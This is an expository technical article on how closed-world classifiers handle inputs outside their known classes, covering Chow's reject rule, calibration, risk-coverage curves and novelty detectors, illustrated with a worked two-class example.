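# Reject options, novelty detection and the expression of ignorance in closed-world classifiers

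## What a closed-world classifier does with a case outside its classes

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a class. For example, it may label an e-mail "spam" or "not spam", a heartbeat as one of several types, or a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object. Its designers list the classes before training. In most classifiers the list is then fixed, and the program assigns every later input to a class on it, even if the input belongs to none of them. Such a classifier is *closed-world*. The classes on its list are its *known classes*, and a class that occurs in use but is missing from the list is an *unknown class*.

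Engineers have two standard remedies for this problem. A *reject option* withholds the answer when no known class gets a high enough probability, and a *novelty detector* flags inputs that differ too much from the training data. Teijeiro and Félix (2016) argue in *On the adoption of abductive reasoning for time series interpretation* that neither expresses ignorance. A reject option expresses doubt between known classes, so it doesn't catch an input from an unknown class that lies far from any boundary between them. A novelty detector can register that an input fits no known class, but it describes every input by the same set of features, so it is hard to identify what part of the input is unintelligible.

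### The assumption in logic

The term "closed world" comes from database theory. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, explains it with an airline's records, which list every flight and the cities it connects. If a search finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, it is sensible to conclude that the flight does not connect them. The *closed-world assumption* applies this reasoning generally, treating any simple positive fact as false if it cannot be proved from the database. Under the open-world assumption, a fact with neither proof nor disproof stays unknown.

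The rule saves a lot of writing. Reiter gives a table of four teachers and three students, with four entries for who teaches whom, and asks which teachers do not teach a certain student. The obvious answer is the two teachers with no entry beside that student. Open-world logic returns nobody, because the table contains no negative facts. To get the obvious answer, someone would have to add the eight "does not teach" facts.

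Reiter says explicitly that the convention presumes total knowledge of the domain, so the database must be complete. If nobody knows whether a teacher has a certain student, the missing entry still becomes a "no". The convention also rules out answers of the form "one or the other". In another of his examples, everyone is in one of two cities, and the database locates only two of the four people. Open-world logic can answer that a third person is in one city or the other, but closed-world answers, by a theorem of the same paper, are always definite. Because the database proves neither location for the third person, the rule denies both, which contradicts the statement that everyone is in one of the two cities.

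### The assumption in a classifier

The closed-world assumption in classifiers differs a little from the one in databases. Reiter, in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Relational Database Theory*, separates the closed-world assumption from domain closure, the assumption that the individuals in the database are all the individuals there are. A fixed list of classes is closer to domain closure, though people who work on classifiers call it "closed world". The default result is also different, because a flight missing from the records leads to a denial that the flight exists, while a class missing from the list leads to an assertion that the input belongs to some other class.

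In *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition*, Zhang, Liu and Suen (2020) state the closed-world assumption for classifiers as follows: there are k classes, fixed in advance, and every training and test sample comes from one of them. They note that this assumption fails when an input is an outlier that belongs to no class, a sample of a new class, or something an adversary has built to land in a confusing region.

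The closed-world assumption is harmless when the list of classes is complete. *Open Horizons* (2025) gives the example of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images that its makers chose to fit ten classes, from airplane to truck. Deployed systems rarely have a complete list. A program that sorts customers' requests by intent will receive requests nobody planned for, and a program that attributes texts to authors will receive texts by people it has no class for. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026) observes that many text systems keep the assumption anyway. Even a model such as CLIP, which matches an image against whatever labels the user types in, still answers with one of those labels, because its usual set-up has no class for abstaining (*RealBirdID*, 2026).

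### How softmax forces an answer

A neural network classifier computes a score s for each of its k classes and converts the scores into probabilities, usually with the *softmax* function:

pⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₖ))

The k fractions have the same denominator, which is the sum of their numerators, so the probabilities sum to one whatever the scores are. Herta and Voigt (2019), in *Radial Prediction Layers*, connect this directly with the closed-world assumption. If all of the probability is divided among the known classes, none remains for a class off the list.

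Softmax also responds only to differences between scores, because adding the same constant c to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator by exp(c), which cancels. Scores of 5 and 3 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do scores of −95 and −97. If the scores measure how well each class fits the input, a class that fits terribly can get the same probability as one that fits well, provided it leads its rival by the same margin. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) base their criticism on this point in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*. They argue that the probability shows which listed class wins, but not whether there is enough evidence to assign the input to any of them. The highest of the k probabilities is the *class confidence*.

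Finally, the classifier returns the class with the highest probability. Apart from ties, every possible input has one, so this rule divides the entire input space among the known classes, including areas with no training data.

A classifier's confidence on inputs far from its training data depends on how it is built. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) covers networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. It proves that when almost any input is multiplied by ever larger numbers, the network's confidence in one class tends to 1. Such a network divides the input space into regions and is linear within each. The scaled input eventually enters a region it never leaves, and there the gap between the highest class score and the others grows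 without limit. The proof requires the mild condition that no two classes have the same linear part in any region. It also requires inputs that can grow without bound, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a maximum.

Hein and colleagues prove the opposite for radial basis function networks. In these networks, scores decay with distance from the training points, so every class gets a probability near 1/k for an input far from all of them. Softmax alone therefore does not cause the false certainty. But a classifier should also give equal probabilities when an input is a real tie between the known classes, and the k probabilities don't distinguish the two situations.

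### A running example with three inputs

A very small classifier shows all of this. It receives one measurement, x. Members of known class A have values of x that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For known class B the mean is 4 and the standard deviation again 1, and the classes are equally common. Bayes' rule then gives

P(B | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(4x − 8)))

which is softmax with a score of 0 for A and 4x − 8 for B. The classifier answers B for every x above 2 and A for every x below it, out to infinity on both sides. In the table, the density is the height of each class's bell curve at x, in other words how readily the class produces values near x.

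| Input | Density under A | Density under B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.5 |
| x = 12 | 2 × 10⁻³² | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 to 17 decimal places |
| x = 4.2 | 0.00006 | 0.39 | 0.9998 |

The input x = 2 lies midway between the classes and could easily have come from either. The input x = 12 is eight standard deviations from the centre of B and twelve from the centre of A. Neither class would produce it in practice, yet the classifier's prediction is more confident here than anywhere near its data. The third input, x = 4.2, comes from an unknown class whose members resemble B on this measurement, so it lies almost exactly where a typical B would.

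None of the probabilities in the last column is a miscalculation. They answer a conditional question, which one can see by splitting the probability that a builder actually wants:

P(B | x) = P(B | x, the class is on the list) × P(the class is on the list | x)

The classifier computes the first factor and takes the second to be 1. If the unknown class has the same distribution as B and is equally common, the second factor at x = 4.2 is about one half, and so is the true probability of B. No amount of data on A and B would reveal this.

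Dropping the sum-to-one constraint helps with only one of the two bad cases. Herta and Voigt replace softmax with a layer that gives each class the probability exp(−βd), where d is the distance from the input's representation to a prototype of the class and β is a constant, so the total can fall well below one. With the centres of A and B as prototypes and β = 1, class B gets 0.0003 at x = 12 and class A gets even less, a clear sign that something is wrong. At x = 4.2, class B gets 0.82, the same as a real B with that measurement would get.

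Inputs like x = 4.2 turn up regularly in experiments. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network's internal representations of dogs largely overlapped with those of cats, because the task had not required features that separate the two. Chen and colleagues measured the problem on photographs of 100 aircraft variants, 50 of which were among the classifier's classes. They looked only at photographs of the other 50 to which the classifier gave a class confidence of at least 0.9. With an older image network, ResNet50, a simple confidence threshold accepted 48% of these as known. With DINOv2, a stronger network, it accepted 87%, although the share of known aircraft correctly classified and accepted had risen from 10% to 50%. The 48% and 87% refer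 to different sets of images, because each network is confident about different ones, but they are evidence against the hope that better features will eliminate the problem.

### Doubt and ignorance

*Doubt* means that the evidence supports two or more known classes about equally, as at x = 2. *Total ignorance* means that the evidence supports no conclusion about the class, as at x = 12. That input may come from an unknown class, a broken instrument, or a B population with more extreme members than the normal curve allows, and we cannot tell which from the measurement.

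*Partial ignorance* lies between them. The evidence settles something but leaves several classes open or part of the input unexplained. A photograph of a paw rules out "bird" and leaves "cat" and "dog". For x = 4.2, the honest answer would also be partial, "B, or something that resembles B on this measurement". A builder could justify that answer only by knowing from another source that such things exist, because the value of x doesn't indicate it.

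A classifier's doubt is an unreliable sign of ignorance, though people often use it as one. Li and colleagues found that networks made much less confident predictions for images showing objects of several known classes than for other images in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, even though the images with several objects came from the same source as the training data. The networks were also about as confident on a set of striped textures, which belong to no known class, as on ordinary inputs.

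### "None of these" and "I do not know"

An obvious fix is to add another entry to the classifier's list of classes, which could mean either "none of these classes" or "I do not know". The first is a claim about the input that can be false and needs evidence against every class on the list, while the second makes no claim about the class. Reiter's databases do not distinguish the two, because they treat a fact as false if it cannot be proved. Teijeiro and Félix keep the distinction and do not count a hypothesis as false merely because attempts to establish it have failed.

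A classifier learns a "none of these" class from examples, as it does any other class, so what it puts there depends on those examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on two known classes, keyboard and porcupine, and a third class for everything else, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the third. The network correctly put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the third class. It did badly on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups or skyscrapers.

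Language models that choose from a list of options have similar difficulties. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 of them on a standard multiple-choice exam and found that performance fell by 30–50% when "none of the above" was the correct answer. Newer systems built specially for such decisions can do worse than general models when no option fits. In *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026), two of these systems were the most accurate on requests that matched a listed intent, at 92%. But several of the nine tested recognised only 6–27% of the requests that matched none, compared with 85% for Google's general model Gemini-3.8-Flash.

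A model's choice of an "I do not know" option is not a reliable sign of ignorance either. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding the option "Unknown" to a set of logic problems led DeepSeek-V4-Flash to choose it 42% of the time and lowered its accuracy from 78% to 53%. Removing the correct answer can have only a small effect, though it ought to matter far more. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), eight current models abstained about 5 percentage points more often on average when the right option was replaced with a wrong one, while their rates with the right option present already ranged from 0% to 63%. How often a model picks such an option seems to depend heavily on the model and the format of the question, so a builder cannot use that rate to measure the model's ignorance.

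### What a builder has to settle first

Before choosing a method, a builder should ask which classes the list leaves out. The unknown class that produced x = 4.2 causes harm because it resembles B, and someone who knows the field can often name such look-alikes in advance. If they matter, it may help to add a second measurement on which they differ from B, because no rule that uses only x can distinguish them from B.

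Whether an explicit "none of these" class is likely to work also depends on why a class was left out. If designers omitted it on purpose, say because the product does not handle such requests, they can usually collect examples of it, which gives the "none of these" class a fair chance. They have nothing to train on if the class was too rare to supply data or did not yet exist. In Li and colleagues' example of autonomous driving, unfamiliar inputs are certain to come and differ each time, so a "none of these" class would have to cover things that resemble none of its examples.

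When the classifier gives no answer, a person or another system has to handle the case. Hein and colleagues suggest redundant sensors in a car and a human doctor in diagnosis. Both require money and time, which limits how many cases the classifier can pass on. Chen and colleagues warn about screening systems that send low-confidence cases to a reviewer and let high-confidence ones through. In the running example, such a system would send x = 2 to the reviewer and act on x = 12 and x = 4.2 without review.

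## Setting a reject option for cases near a boundary

At x = 2 in the running example, classes A and B are equally likely, so either answer has an even chance of being wrong. It may be better to give no answer and send the case to a person. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, worked out when rejection is better for machines that read printed characters. Worn print and noise in the device made some characters hard to tell apart. Chow assigned a loss to each outcome (a correct reading, a wrong one or a rejection) and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss.

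### Chow's rule

Let a correct answer cost C, a rejection R and an error E, where C < R < E. If the most probable class has probability p, an answer costs C with probability p and E with probability 1 − p, which comes to pC + (1 − p)E on average. A rejection costs R whatever the class. Rejection is therefore cheaper when

p < (E − R) / (E − C)

Most authors set C = 0 and E = 1, which makes the right-hand side 1 − R. *Chow's rule* is to reject when class confidence is below this threshold. It gives the lowest expected cost if the classifier's probabilities are correct.

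Suppose a rejection has a loss of 0.1, so that ten rejections are as bad as one error. The threshold is then 0.9. In the running example, the probability of B reaches 0.9 where 4x − 8 = ln 9, at x ≈ 2.55. By symmetry, the probability of A falls to 0.9 at x ≈ 1.45. The classifier rejects inputs between these two values.

About 6.8% of inputs from the known classes lie in that band. The reject option reduces the share of known cases the classifier gets wrong from 2.3% to 0.5%, and the average loss per case from 0.023 to 0.012. However, about three quarters of the withheld answers would have been right.

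The threshold depends on the losses assigned to rejections and errors. If an error has a loss of 1, a two-class rule never rejects anything when a rejection has a loss of 0.5 or more, because confidence in the most probable class is never below 0.5. With k classes, the corresponding limit is 1 − 1/k.

Some errors may also be worse than others. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give the general rule, which is to find the answer with the lowest expected loss and reject if that loss exceeds the loss for a rejection. Suppose the loss is 10 for calling an A "B", 1 for calling a B "A", and still 0.1 for a rejection. The classifier should then answer "B" only if the probability of A is below 0.01. The band now runs from 1.45 to 3.15, extending much further into B's side.

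Chow's second paper on the subject, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), relates the error rate to the reject rate. If a builder raises the threshold slightly from 0.9, the newly withheld cases all have a class confidence of about 0.9, so about one in ten of them would have been an error. Adding up such steps gives the error rate at any threshold from the reject rates alone. In principle, a builder can therefore estimate the error rate from unlabelled cases by counting how many the classifier would withhold at each threshold, though the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the probabilities.

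### Calibrating the probabilities

A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence in a class matches how often it is right. For example, it correctly classifies 90% of the inputs to which it gives a confidence of 0.9. Modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated, as *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) notes, citing earlier work.

Poor calibration moves the rejection band. Suppose training has left the scores in the running example twice as large as they should be. The classifier then gives B a probability of 0.9 at x = 2.27, where the true probability is 0.75. With the threshold at 0.9, it withholds an answer on only 3.1% of known cases, and its errors rise from 0.5% to 1.1% of known cases. Nothing in the classifier's output shows the builder that it is rejecting fewer cases and making more errors than intended.

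A common remedy is *temperature scaling*, which divides every score by a constant T before softmax. The builder picks the T that makes the resulting probabilities best fit the labels of examples kept out of training. Here T = 2 corrects the miscalibration completely. Real miscalibration is rarely so uniform, and one constant cannot correct a network that is overconfident about some kinds of input and underconfident about others.

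Heng and Soh prove that if class confidence equals the chance of a correct answer at every input, no other rule lets through fewer errors than a threshold on class confidence while withholding the same share of correct answers. This condition is stricter than ordinary calibration, which only requires confidence to match accuracy on average. For example, a classifier that gives every photograph a confidence of 0.9 is calibrated if it is right about 95% of the clear ones and 85% of an equal number of blurred ones. But a rule that could distinguish the two groups would let through fewer errors by rejecting blurred photographs first.

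Chow's rule no longer guarantees the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes using a separate threshold for each class instead. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), adds that separate thresholds also suit problems where errors on some classes cost more, but that setting them takes more data. For two classes, the survey describes an alternative that does not assume the probabilities are accurate. It measures how often the classifier is right and wrong on each class at every possible threshold, then picks the thresholds with the lowest total cost.

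A builder who wants to withhold the least certain 10% of cases only needs a score that ranks the cases correctly. Heng and Soh also tested the gap between the two highest scores before softmax. Temperature scaling divides every gap by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking. In their experiments on images and text, the gap generally did better than class confidence. These experiments mostly used inputs whose appearance had changed while the classes stayed the same.

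### Reading a threshold off the risk-coverage curve

The cost of a rejection is often unknown. Franc and colleagues point out that errors and rejections may have costs in different units, such as a missed diagnosis and minutes of a doctor's time. The builder can then set a target for coverage or selective risk instead. *Coverage* is the share of cases the classifier answers, and *selective risk* is the average cost of its answers, which is the error rate among answered cases if every error costs 1. The *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes. Some of its points for the running example are as follows.

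| Threshold | Rejects x between | Coverage | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never rejects | 100% | 2.3% |
| 0.8 | 1.65 and 2.35 | 96.0% | 0.99% |
| 0.9 | 1.45 and 2.55 | 93.2% | 0.58% |
| 0.95 | 1.26 and 2.74 | 90.0% | 0.35% |
| 0.99 | 0.85 and 3.15 | 80.3% | 0.10% |

A builder who knows that a rejection carries a loss of 0.1 sets the confidence threshold at 0.9. One who can tolerate a 1% error rate among answers can lower it to about 0.8, and one whose staff can review a fifth of all cases can raise it to about 0.99. Franc and colleagues prove that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule. The classifier answers when the expected loss of answering is below some threshold, rejects when it is above, and if necessary tosses a weighted coin when the two are equal. The coin matters only if many inputs share exactly the same expected loss. Builders can therefore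 specify a rejection loss, a maximum error rate or a minimum coverage, depending on what they know, without needing a different method.

In the table, a threshold of 0.8 is enough to keep the error rate at or below 1%, because the rate is an average over all answers and most of them are nearly certain. A common mistake is to set the threshold at 0.99 so that each answer is at least 99% certain, which would make the classifier withhold five times as many cases as necessary.

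In practice, one trains the classifier, calibrates it on held-out labelled examples, and then computes coverage and error rate at each threshold on a second held-out labelled set. That second set has to be large if the target is strict. With 1,000 cases from the running example and a threshold of 0.99, the classifier answers about 800 and makes less than one error on average, so the measured error rate could easily be zero or twice the true rate. Checking the chosen threshold on fresh data is worthwhile, because a low error rate on the sample used to choose it will be partly due to luck.

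Researchers often compare two classifiers by the area under the risk-coverage curve, which Franc and colleagues interpret as the expected selective risk when the target coverage is picked at random. A builder who already knows the required coverage should instead compare the risks at that coverage, because the classifier with the smaller area may well have the higher risk there.

### Sources of ambiguity and the place of the rejector

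Hendrickx and colleagues call this kind of rejection *ambiguity rejection*. They describe two situations that warrant it, and more training data will not resolve either one.

In one, the classes really overlap, so the input does not determine the class, perhaps because a useful measurement is missing. The doubt at x = 2 in the running example is of this kind.

In the other, the type of model is wrong for the task, for instance when a model can only draw straight boundaries and the true boundary is curved. Class confidence is a much poorer guide here. Suppose class A had a small second cluster around x = 8. A model limited to a single boundary would label those members B with more confidence than it has for a typical B at x = 4. A builder can find such cases by checking confident errors on held-out data, but no threshold on that model's confidence will separate them from correct answers.

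The survey also distinguishes three ways to connect the rejector to the classifier. A *separated* rejector filters cases before they reach the classifier and does not use the classifier's output. This design works with any classifier, avoids running the classifier on rejected cases, and makes clear why a case was rejected. But it cannot account for where the classifier tends to make mistakes, so builders use it mainly to detect novelty.

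A *dependent* rejector uses the classifier's output, and the standard example is a threshold on class confidence. Builders can add one to a classifier they already have. How well it works depends on the measure of confidence. Instead of using softmax, some systems train several models and reject an input when their predictions disagree. Others change the input slightly and reject it if the prediction changes. In the running example, both methods would reject x = 2, but neither would reject x = 12 as long as every model's boundary is near 2.

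In an *integrated* rejector, prediction and rejection are parts of one model. One type, based on support vector machines (classifiers that separate classes with a flat boundary), learns two parallel boundaries and rejects whatever falls between them. Another is a neural network with an additional output for rejection. Because the model learns both tasks together, it can ignore training examples it will reject and fit the others better. However, it needs a specially designed training method, and changing the rejection rate may mean retraining the model, so drawing a risk-coverage curve takes a lot of computation.

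When a classifier already works and its classes genuinely overlap, a dependent rejector is the natural first choice. An integrated rejector is worth the effort mainly when the model has to be small or simple and can't fit all of the data well.

### Why the rule accepts unknown classes

Chow's rule accepts the other two inputs of the running example because class confidence is 0.9998 at x = 4.2 and practically 1 at x = 12, both above 0.9.

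A higher threshold doesn't solve the problem. To reject x = 4.2, the classifier would also have to withhold its answer for every case between −0.2 and 4.2, which is 58% of all known cases. To reject x = 12, it would have to withhold nearly all its answers.

*A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) describes the same failure in support vector machines, which measure confidence by distance from the boundary. A support vector machine that separates bicycles from airplanes will label an unknown object far out on the airplane side as an airplane with very high confidence.

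The risk-coverage curve does not show this if the held-out examples all come from known classes. Suppose 5% of inputs in use come from unknown classes and lie as far from the boundary as x = 12. At a threshold of 0.9, the classifier answers all of them wrongly, and its error rate among answers is 5.9%, ten times the 0.58% in the table.

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) explain the gap in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* by deriving the best rule for a classifier that faces both doubtful cases and unknown classes. This rule reduces to Chow's rule when there is no penalty for accepting an input from an unknown class.

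### How the unknown class cancels out

Apart from distance, Chow's rule can also fail because the classifier ignores unknown classes. Suppose that at some input the true probabilities are 0.095 for A, 0.005 for B and 0.9 for an unknown class. A classifier trained only on A and B can at best learn their relative probabilities. Its outputs must sum to one, so it divides 0.095 and 0.005 by their total, 0.1, and gives 0.95 for A and 0.05 for B. Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.9 then accepts the answer "A", which is correct less than 10% of the time.

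In general, if q is the probability of the unknown class at an input, then for every known class

reported probability = true probability / (1 − q)

Narasimhan and colleagues derive this for a perfectly trained classifier. Leaving the unknown class out of the training data removes its share from the total but does not change the proportions among the known classes. If the true probabilities had been 0.00095 and 0.00005 for the known classes and 0.999 for the unknown class, the classifier would still have reported 0.95 and 0.05. A class confidence of 0.95 is therefore compatible with any value of q below 1, and better training or calibration on the known classes cannot narrow that range.

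Their Lemma 3.2 gives the best rule when exactly one class is missing from the list and the only concern is to separate it from the others, so that confusing A with B costs nothing. The rule is to reject when q exceeds a threshold t, where

t = z / (1 + z)

and z is the cost of rejecting known inputs times the share of unknown inputs in use, divided by the cost of accepting unknown inputs times the share of known ones. (The costs apply to the rates of error within each group, which is why the shares come in.) If the two costs are equal and half of all inputs are unknown, z is 1 and t is 0.5.

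The lemma then restates the rule in terms of class confidence. Let m be the highest true probability of any known class at the input. The classifier should reject when

class confidence ≥ m / (1 − t)

This rule looks like the reverse of Chow's rule because it rejects when confidence is high, and Narasimhan and colleagues call it the "precise opposite" of the usual method. But the right-hand side contains m, so the threshold changes from input to input, and the rule is not advice to distrust confident predictions.

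With t = 0.5, the input above (m = 0.095) has a threshold of 0.095 / 0.5 = 0.19. Its class confidence of 0.95 exceeds this, so the rule rejects it. For an input with true probabilities of 0.855, 0.045 and 0.1, the classifier again outputs 0.95 and 0.05, but the threshold is 0.855 / 0.5 = 1.71. No probability can reach that, so the rule accepts the input. The two inputs need opposite decisions even though they have the same class confidence. Class confidence is itself m / (1 − q), so m drops out of the comparison and the decision depends only on q and t. A builder can't apply the lemma directly, because the classifier has no access to m or q.

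In Example 3.3 of the same paper, an extreme case, all the known classes are equally likely at every input. With two known classes, class confidence is 0.5 everywhere, whatever the probability of the unknown class. A fixed threshold above 0.5 rejects every input and one below 0.5 accepts every input, but the right decision depends entirely on q. (The paper prints the condition for rejection with the inequality reversed, but its conclusion holds.) Lemma 3.4 generalises the example by showing that any fixed threshold gives wrong decisions for some set of true probabilities.

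These worst-case results show that class confidence need not contain any information about unknown classes. They do not show how much it contains for a particular network and kind of input.

### ReLU networks far from their data

Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's confidence in one class tends to 1 as almost any input is scaled up, so real networks also fail far from their data. The theorem assumes that no two classes have the same linear part in any region. They think it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this condition, but they know of no way to enforce it.

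The classifier in the running example is the simplest case, with one region and slopes of 0 and 4 for the scores of A and B. If we multiply any positive x by a large enough number, the probability the classifier assigns to B gets as close to 1 as we like. The same happens to the probability of A when x is negative.

Any reject threshold below 1 therefore accepts some inputs that are arbitrarily far from the training data. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because it only divides the gap between the scores of A and B by a constant, and that gap grows without limit. At x = 12 the gap is 40, so even with T = 10 the class confidence is 0.98. The same temperature lowers the confidence for a typical B at x = 4 to 0.69, which is too low to be useful.

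The theorem doesn't give the distance to such inputs, and it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded. It also doesn't cover inputs like x = 4.2, which are close to the training data.

Their own remedy is to train the network on batches that are half ordinary images and half noise. They make the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then smoothing the result. The network learns to classify the images and to give all classes equal probability on the noise. Networks trained this way are still very confident about images close to the noise images. A second version therefore searches around each noise image during training for the variant with the highest class confidence and lowers the confidence there.

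Hein and colleagues report that the second version made networks much less confident on noise and on photographs from unrelated datasets, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) lists the method among the available detectors. After this training, an ordinary threshold on class confidence separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

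This is evidence that a reject option can detect some novelty if the network is trained for it, but there is no guarantee that it will. For radial basis function networks, Hein and colleagues could calculate a distance from the training data beyond which all classes get nearly equal probabilities. They considered proving something similar for other neural networks a very important open problem. The noise images are also unlike any real photograph by design, so there is no particular reason to expect the training to help with an unknown class that closely resembles a known one.

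### Confidence as a sign of novelty in practice

Even so, class confidence is often lower on unknown classes. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that this confidence separates known from unknown classes better as the classifier gets better at telling its own classes apart. The reverse was also plausible, since such a classifier might have specialised too much in those classes.

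They trained small networks on some of the classes in standard image collections and kept the other classes for testing. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen image from an unknown class gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen image from a known class. Guessing gives 0.5. Across three methods and several collections, the correlation between AUROC and accuracy on the known classes was 0.95.

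They then tested a range of larger networks that could recognise the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes on two sets of 1,000 other classes. The correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Within the ResNet family of networks, it was at least 0.99 on both sets. One network, a vision transformer, didn't fit the trend, but its earlier training had included some of the supposedly unknown classes.

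They concluded that the classifier should be improved first. With longer training, more varied training images and similar measures, a simple threshold on the highest score before softmax, instead of on class confidence, matched or beat specialised methods on most of the standard benchmarks.

Their explanation of the trend is less convincing than the trend itself. They argue that more accurate networks should be better calibrated, and that a well-calibrated network should be less confident about unknown classes. But calibration concerns only the known classes. The classifier in the running example is perfectly calibrated on A and B, yet it is almost certain at x = 12. More plausibly, many unknown objects share features with several known classes and so fall between them, where confidence is low. If so, the method works to the extent that unknown classes happen to fall near a boundary.

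Narasimhan and colleagues later qualified this finding, objecting that the highest score, like class confidence, contains no information about the unknown class and can fail for the same reason. The running example supports their objection. Scores of 0 for A and 4x − 8 for B give a highest score of 8 at x = 4 and 40 at x = 12, so x = 12 looks more familiar than a typical B. Scores of −x²/2 for A and −(x − 4)²/2 for B give the same probabilities everywhere, because they also differ by 4x − 8, but their highest score is 0 at x = 4 and −32 at x = 12, so x = 12 looks unfamiliar. Training that depends only on the probabilities does not favor either pair. In Narasimhan and colleagues' experiments, the highest score beat class confidence in every comparison where the known classes came from CIFAR-100, a collection of small images, but in only two of eight with ImageNet.

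Chen and colleagues' aircraft photographs suggest a different limit, because the network that recognised known aircraft better also accepted a larger share of the unknown aircraft it was confident about. This is compatible with the correlation Vaze and colleagues found, because AUROC averages over all pairs of known and unknown images. It can improve when the easy unknowns get lower scores, even if the unknowns that most resemble a known class still get a confidence close to 1.

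## Adding a novelty detector for unfamiliar cases

A reject option accepts x = 12 because class confidence is high there. A novelty detector adds a separate check by scoring how unlike the training data each input is, and the classifier answers only if the score does not exceed a threshold. Neural network researchers usually call this *out-of-distribution detection*.

Builders rarely have examples of unknown classes, so they normally use known cases to set the threshold, based on how many false alarms they can accept. The main detectors differ in how they compute the score.

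### Estimated density

The most direct score is p(x), the density of the known classes combined. In the running example, this is the average of the two bell curves. If the builder accepts false alarms on 1% of known cases, the detector flags inputs with a density below about 0.013, which means x below −2.33 or above 6.33. Half of the false alarms are unusually low members of A, and half are unusually high members of B.

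| Input | Density p(x) | Squared distance to nearest class centre | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2 | 0.054 | 4 | accepts |
| x = 12 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 64 | flags |
| x = 4.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | accepts |

The detector catches x = 12, which no useful reject threshold could catch. It correctly accepts x = 2, because both known classes produce such values fairly often and the doubt is about which class the input belongs to. It also accepts x = 4.2, where the density is close to its maximum. To flag that input, the builder would have to raise the detector's threshold until it also flagged 84% of known cases.

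*Known Meets Unknown* (2025) reports the same limit for a very different detector, which slightly changes a network's parameters and measures how much its predictions vary. The detector fails on unknown classes that closely resemble known ones, and the paper attributes this to the overlap between the classes, not to a fault in the measure.

Density is easy to estimate for a single measurement but much harder for a photograph, which may consist of 150,000 numbers. Most detectors for neural networks therefore work with a smaller set of numbers.

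### Distance in feature space

A neural network turns an input into successive lists of numbers and computes the class scores from the last list. The numbers in that last list, usually a few hundred or a few thousand, are the input's *features*. Members of the same class tend to have similar features, so a detector can judge how unfamiliar a new input is by measuring how far its features lie from those of the training examples.

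The usual measure is the *Mahalanobis distance*. The builder averages the features of each class's training examples to get its centre μ, and computes a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies within the classes and which features vary together. For an input with features f, the squared distance is

D² = the smallest value, over all known classes c, of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

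Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the known classes vary little. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. An input that is 2 above the centre on both features has a D² of 4.2, because known examples often deviate that way. An input that is 2 above on one and 2 below on the other has a D² of 80, although its Euclidean distance from the centre is the same.

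The running example has one feature with variance 1, so D² is the squared distance to the nearer centre. A threshold of 5.4, the square of 2.33, flags the same inputs as the density threshold. Another common detector uses the distance to the k-th nearest training example, which avoids any assumption about the shape of a class.

### The classifier's own scores

Some detectors need only what the classifier has already computed. The simplest uses class confidence. Others use the highest score before softmax, or the entropy of the probabilities, which is greatest when all known classes are equally likely. The *energy score* combines all the scores before softmax:

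log(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₖ))

A low value counts as a sign of novelty. As with the highest score, the result depends on which scores the network happened to learn. With the scores 0 and 4x − 8 from the earlier comparison, x = 12 again looks more familiar than a typical B. With the other pair, −x²/2 and −(x − 4)²/2, the energy score equals log p(x) plus a constant, so the detector flags the same inputs as a threshold on p(x).

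### Bounding the region of each class

Research on *open-set recognition* tried to build the check into the classifier. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, credit Scheirer and colleagues with the first formal statement of the problem, in 2013. Scheirer's group called the space far from all training data "open space" and measured the risk of labelling it as

open space risk = labelled open space / all labelled space

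Here "labelled" means that the classifier assigns a known class. In the running example, suppose we treat everything outside −2.33 to 6.33 as open space and consider values of x from −20 to 20. The original classifier labels all 40 units, of which 31.3 are open space, so the risk is 31.3/40 = 0.78. This risk approaches 1 as we widen the range. Adding the density detector reduces it to 0. The measure does not assess how the classifier handles x = 4.2, because that point lies well inside the space the known classes occupy.

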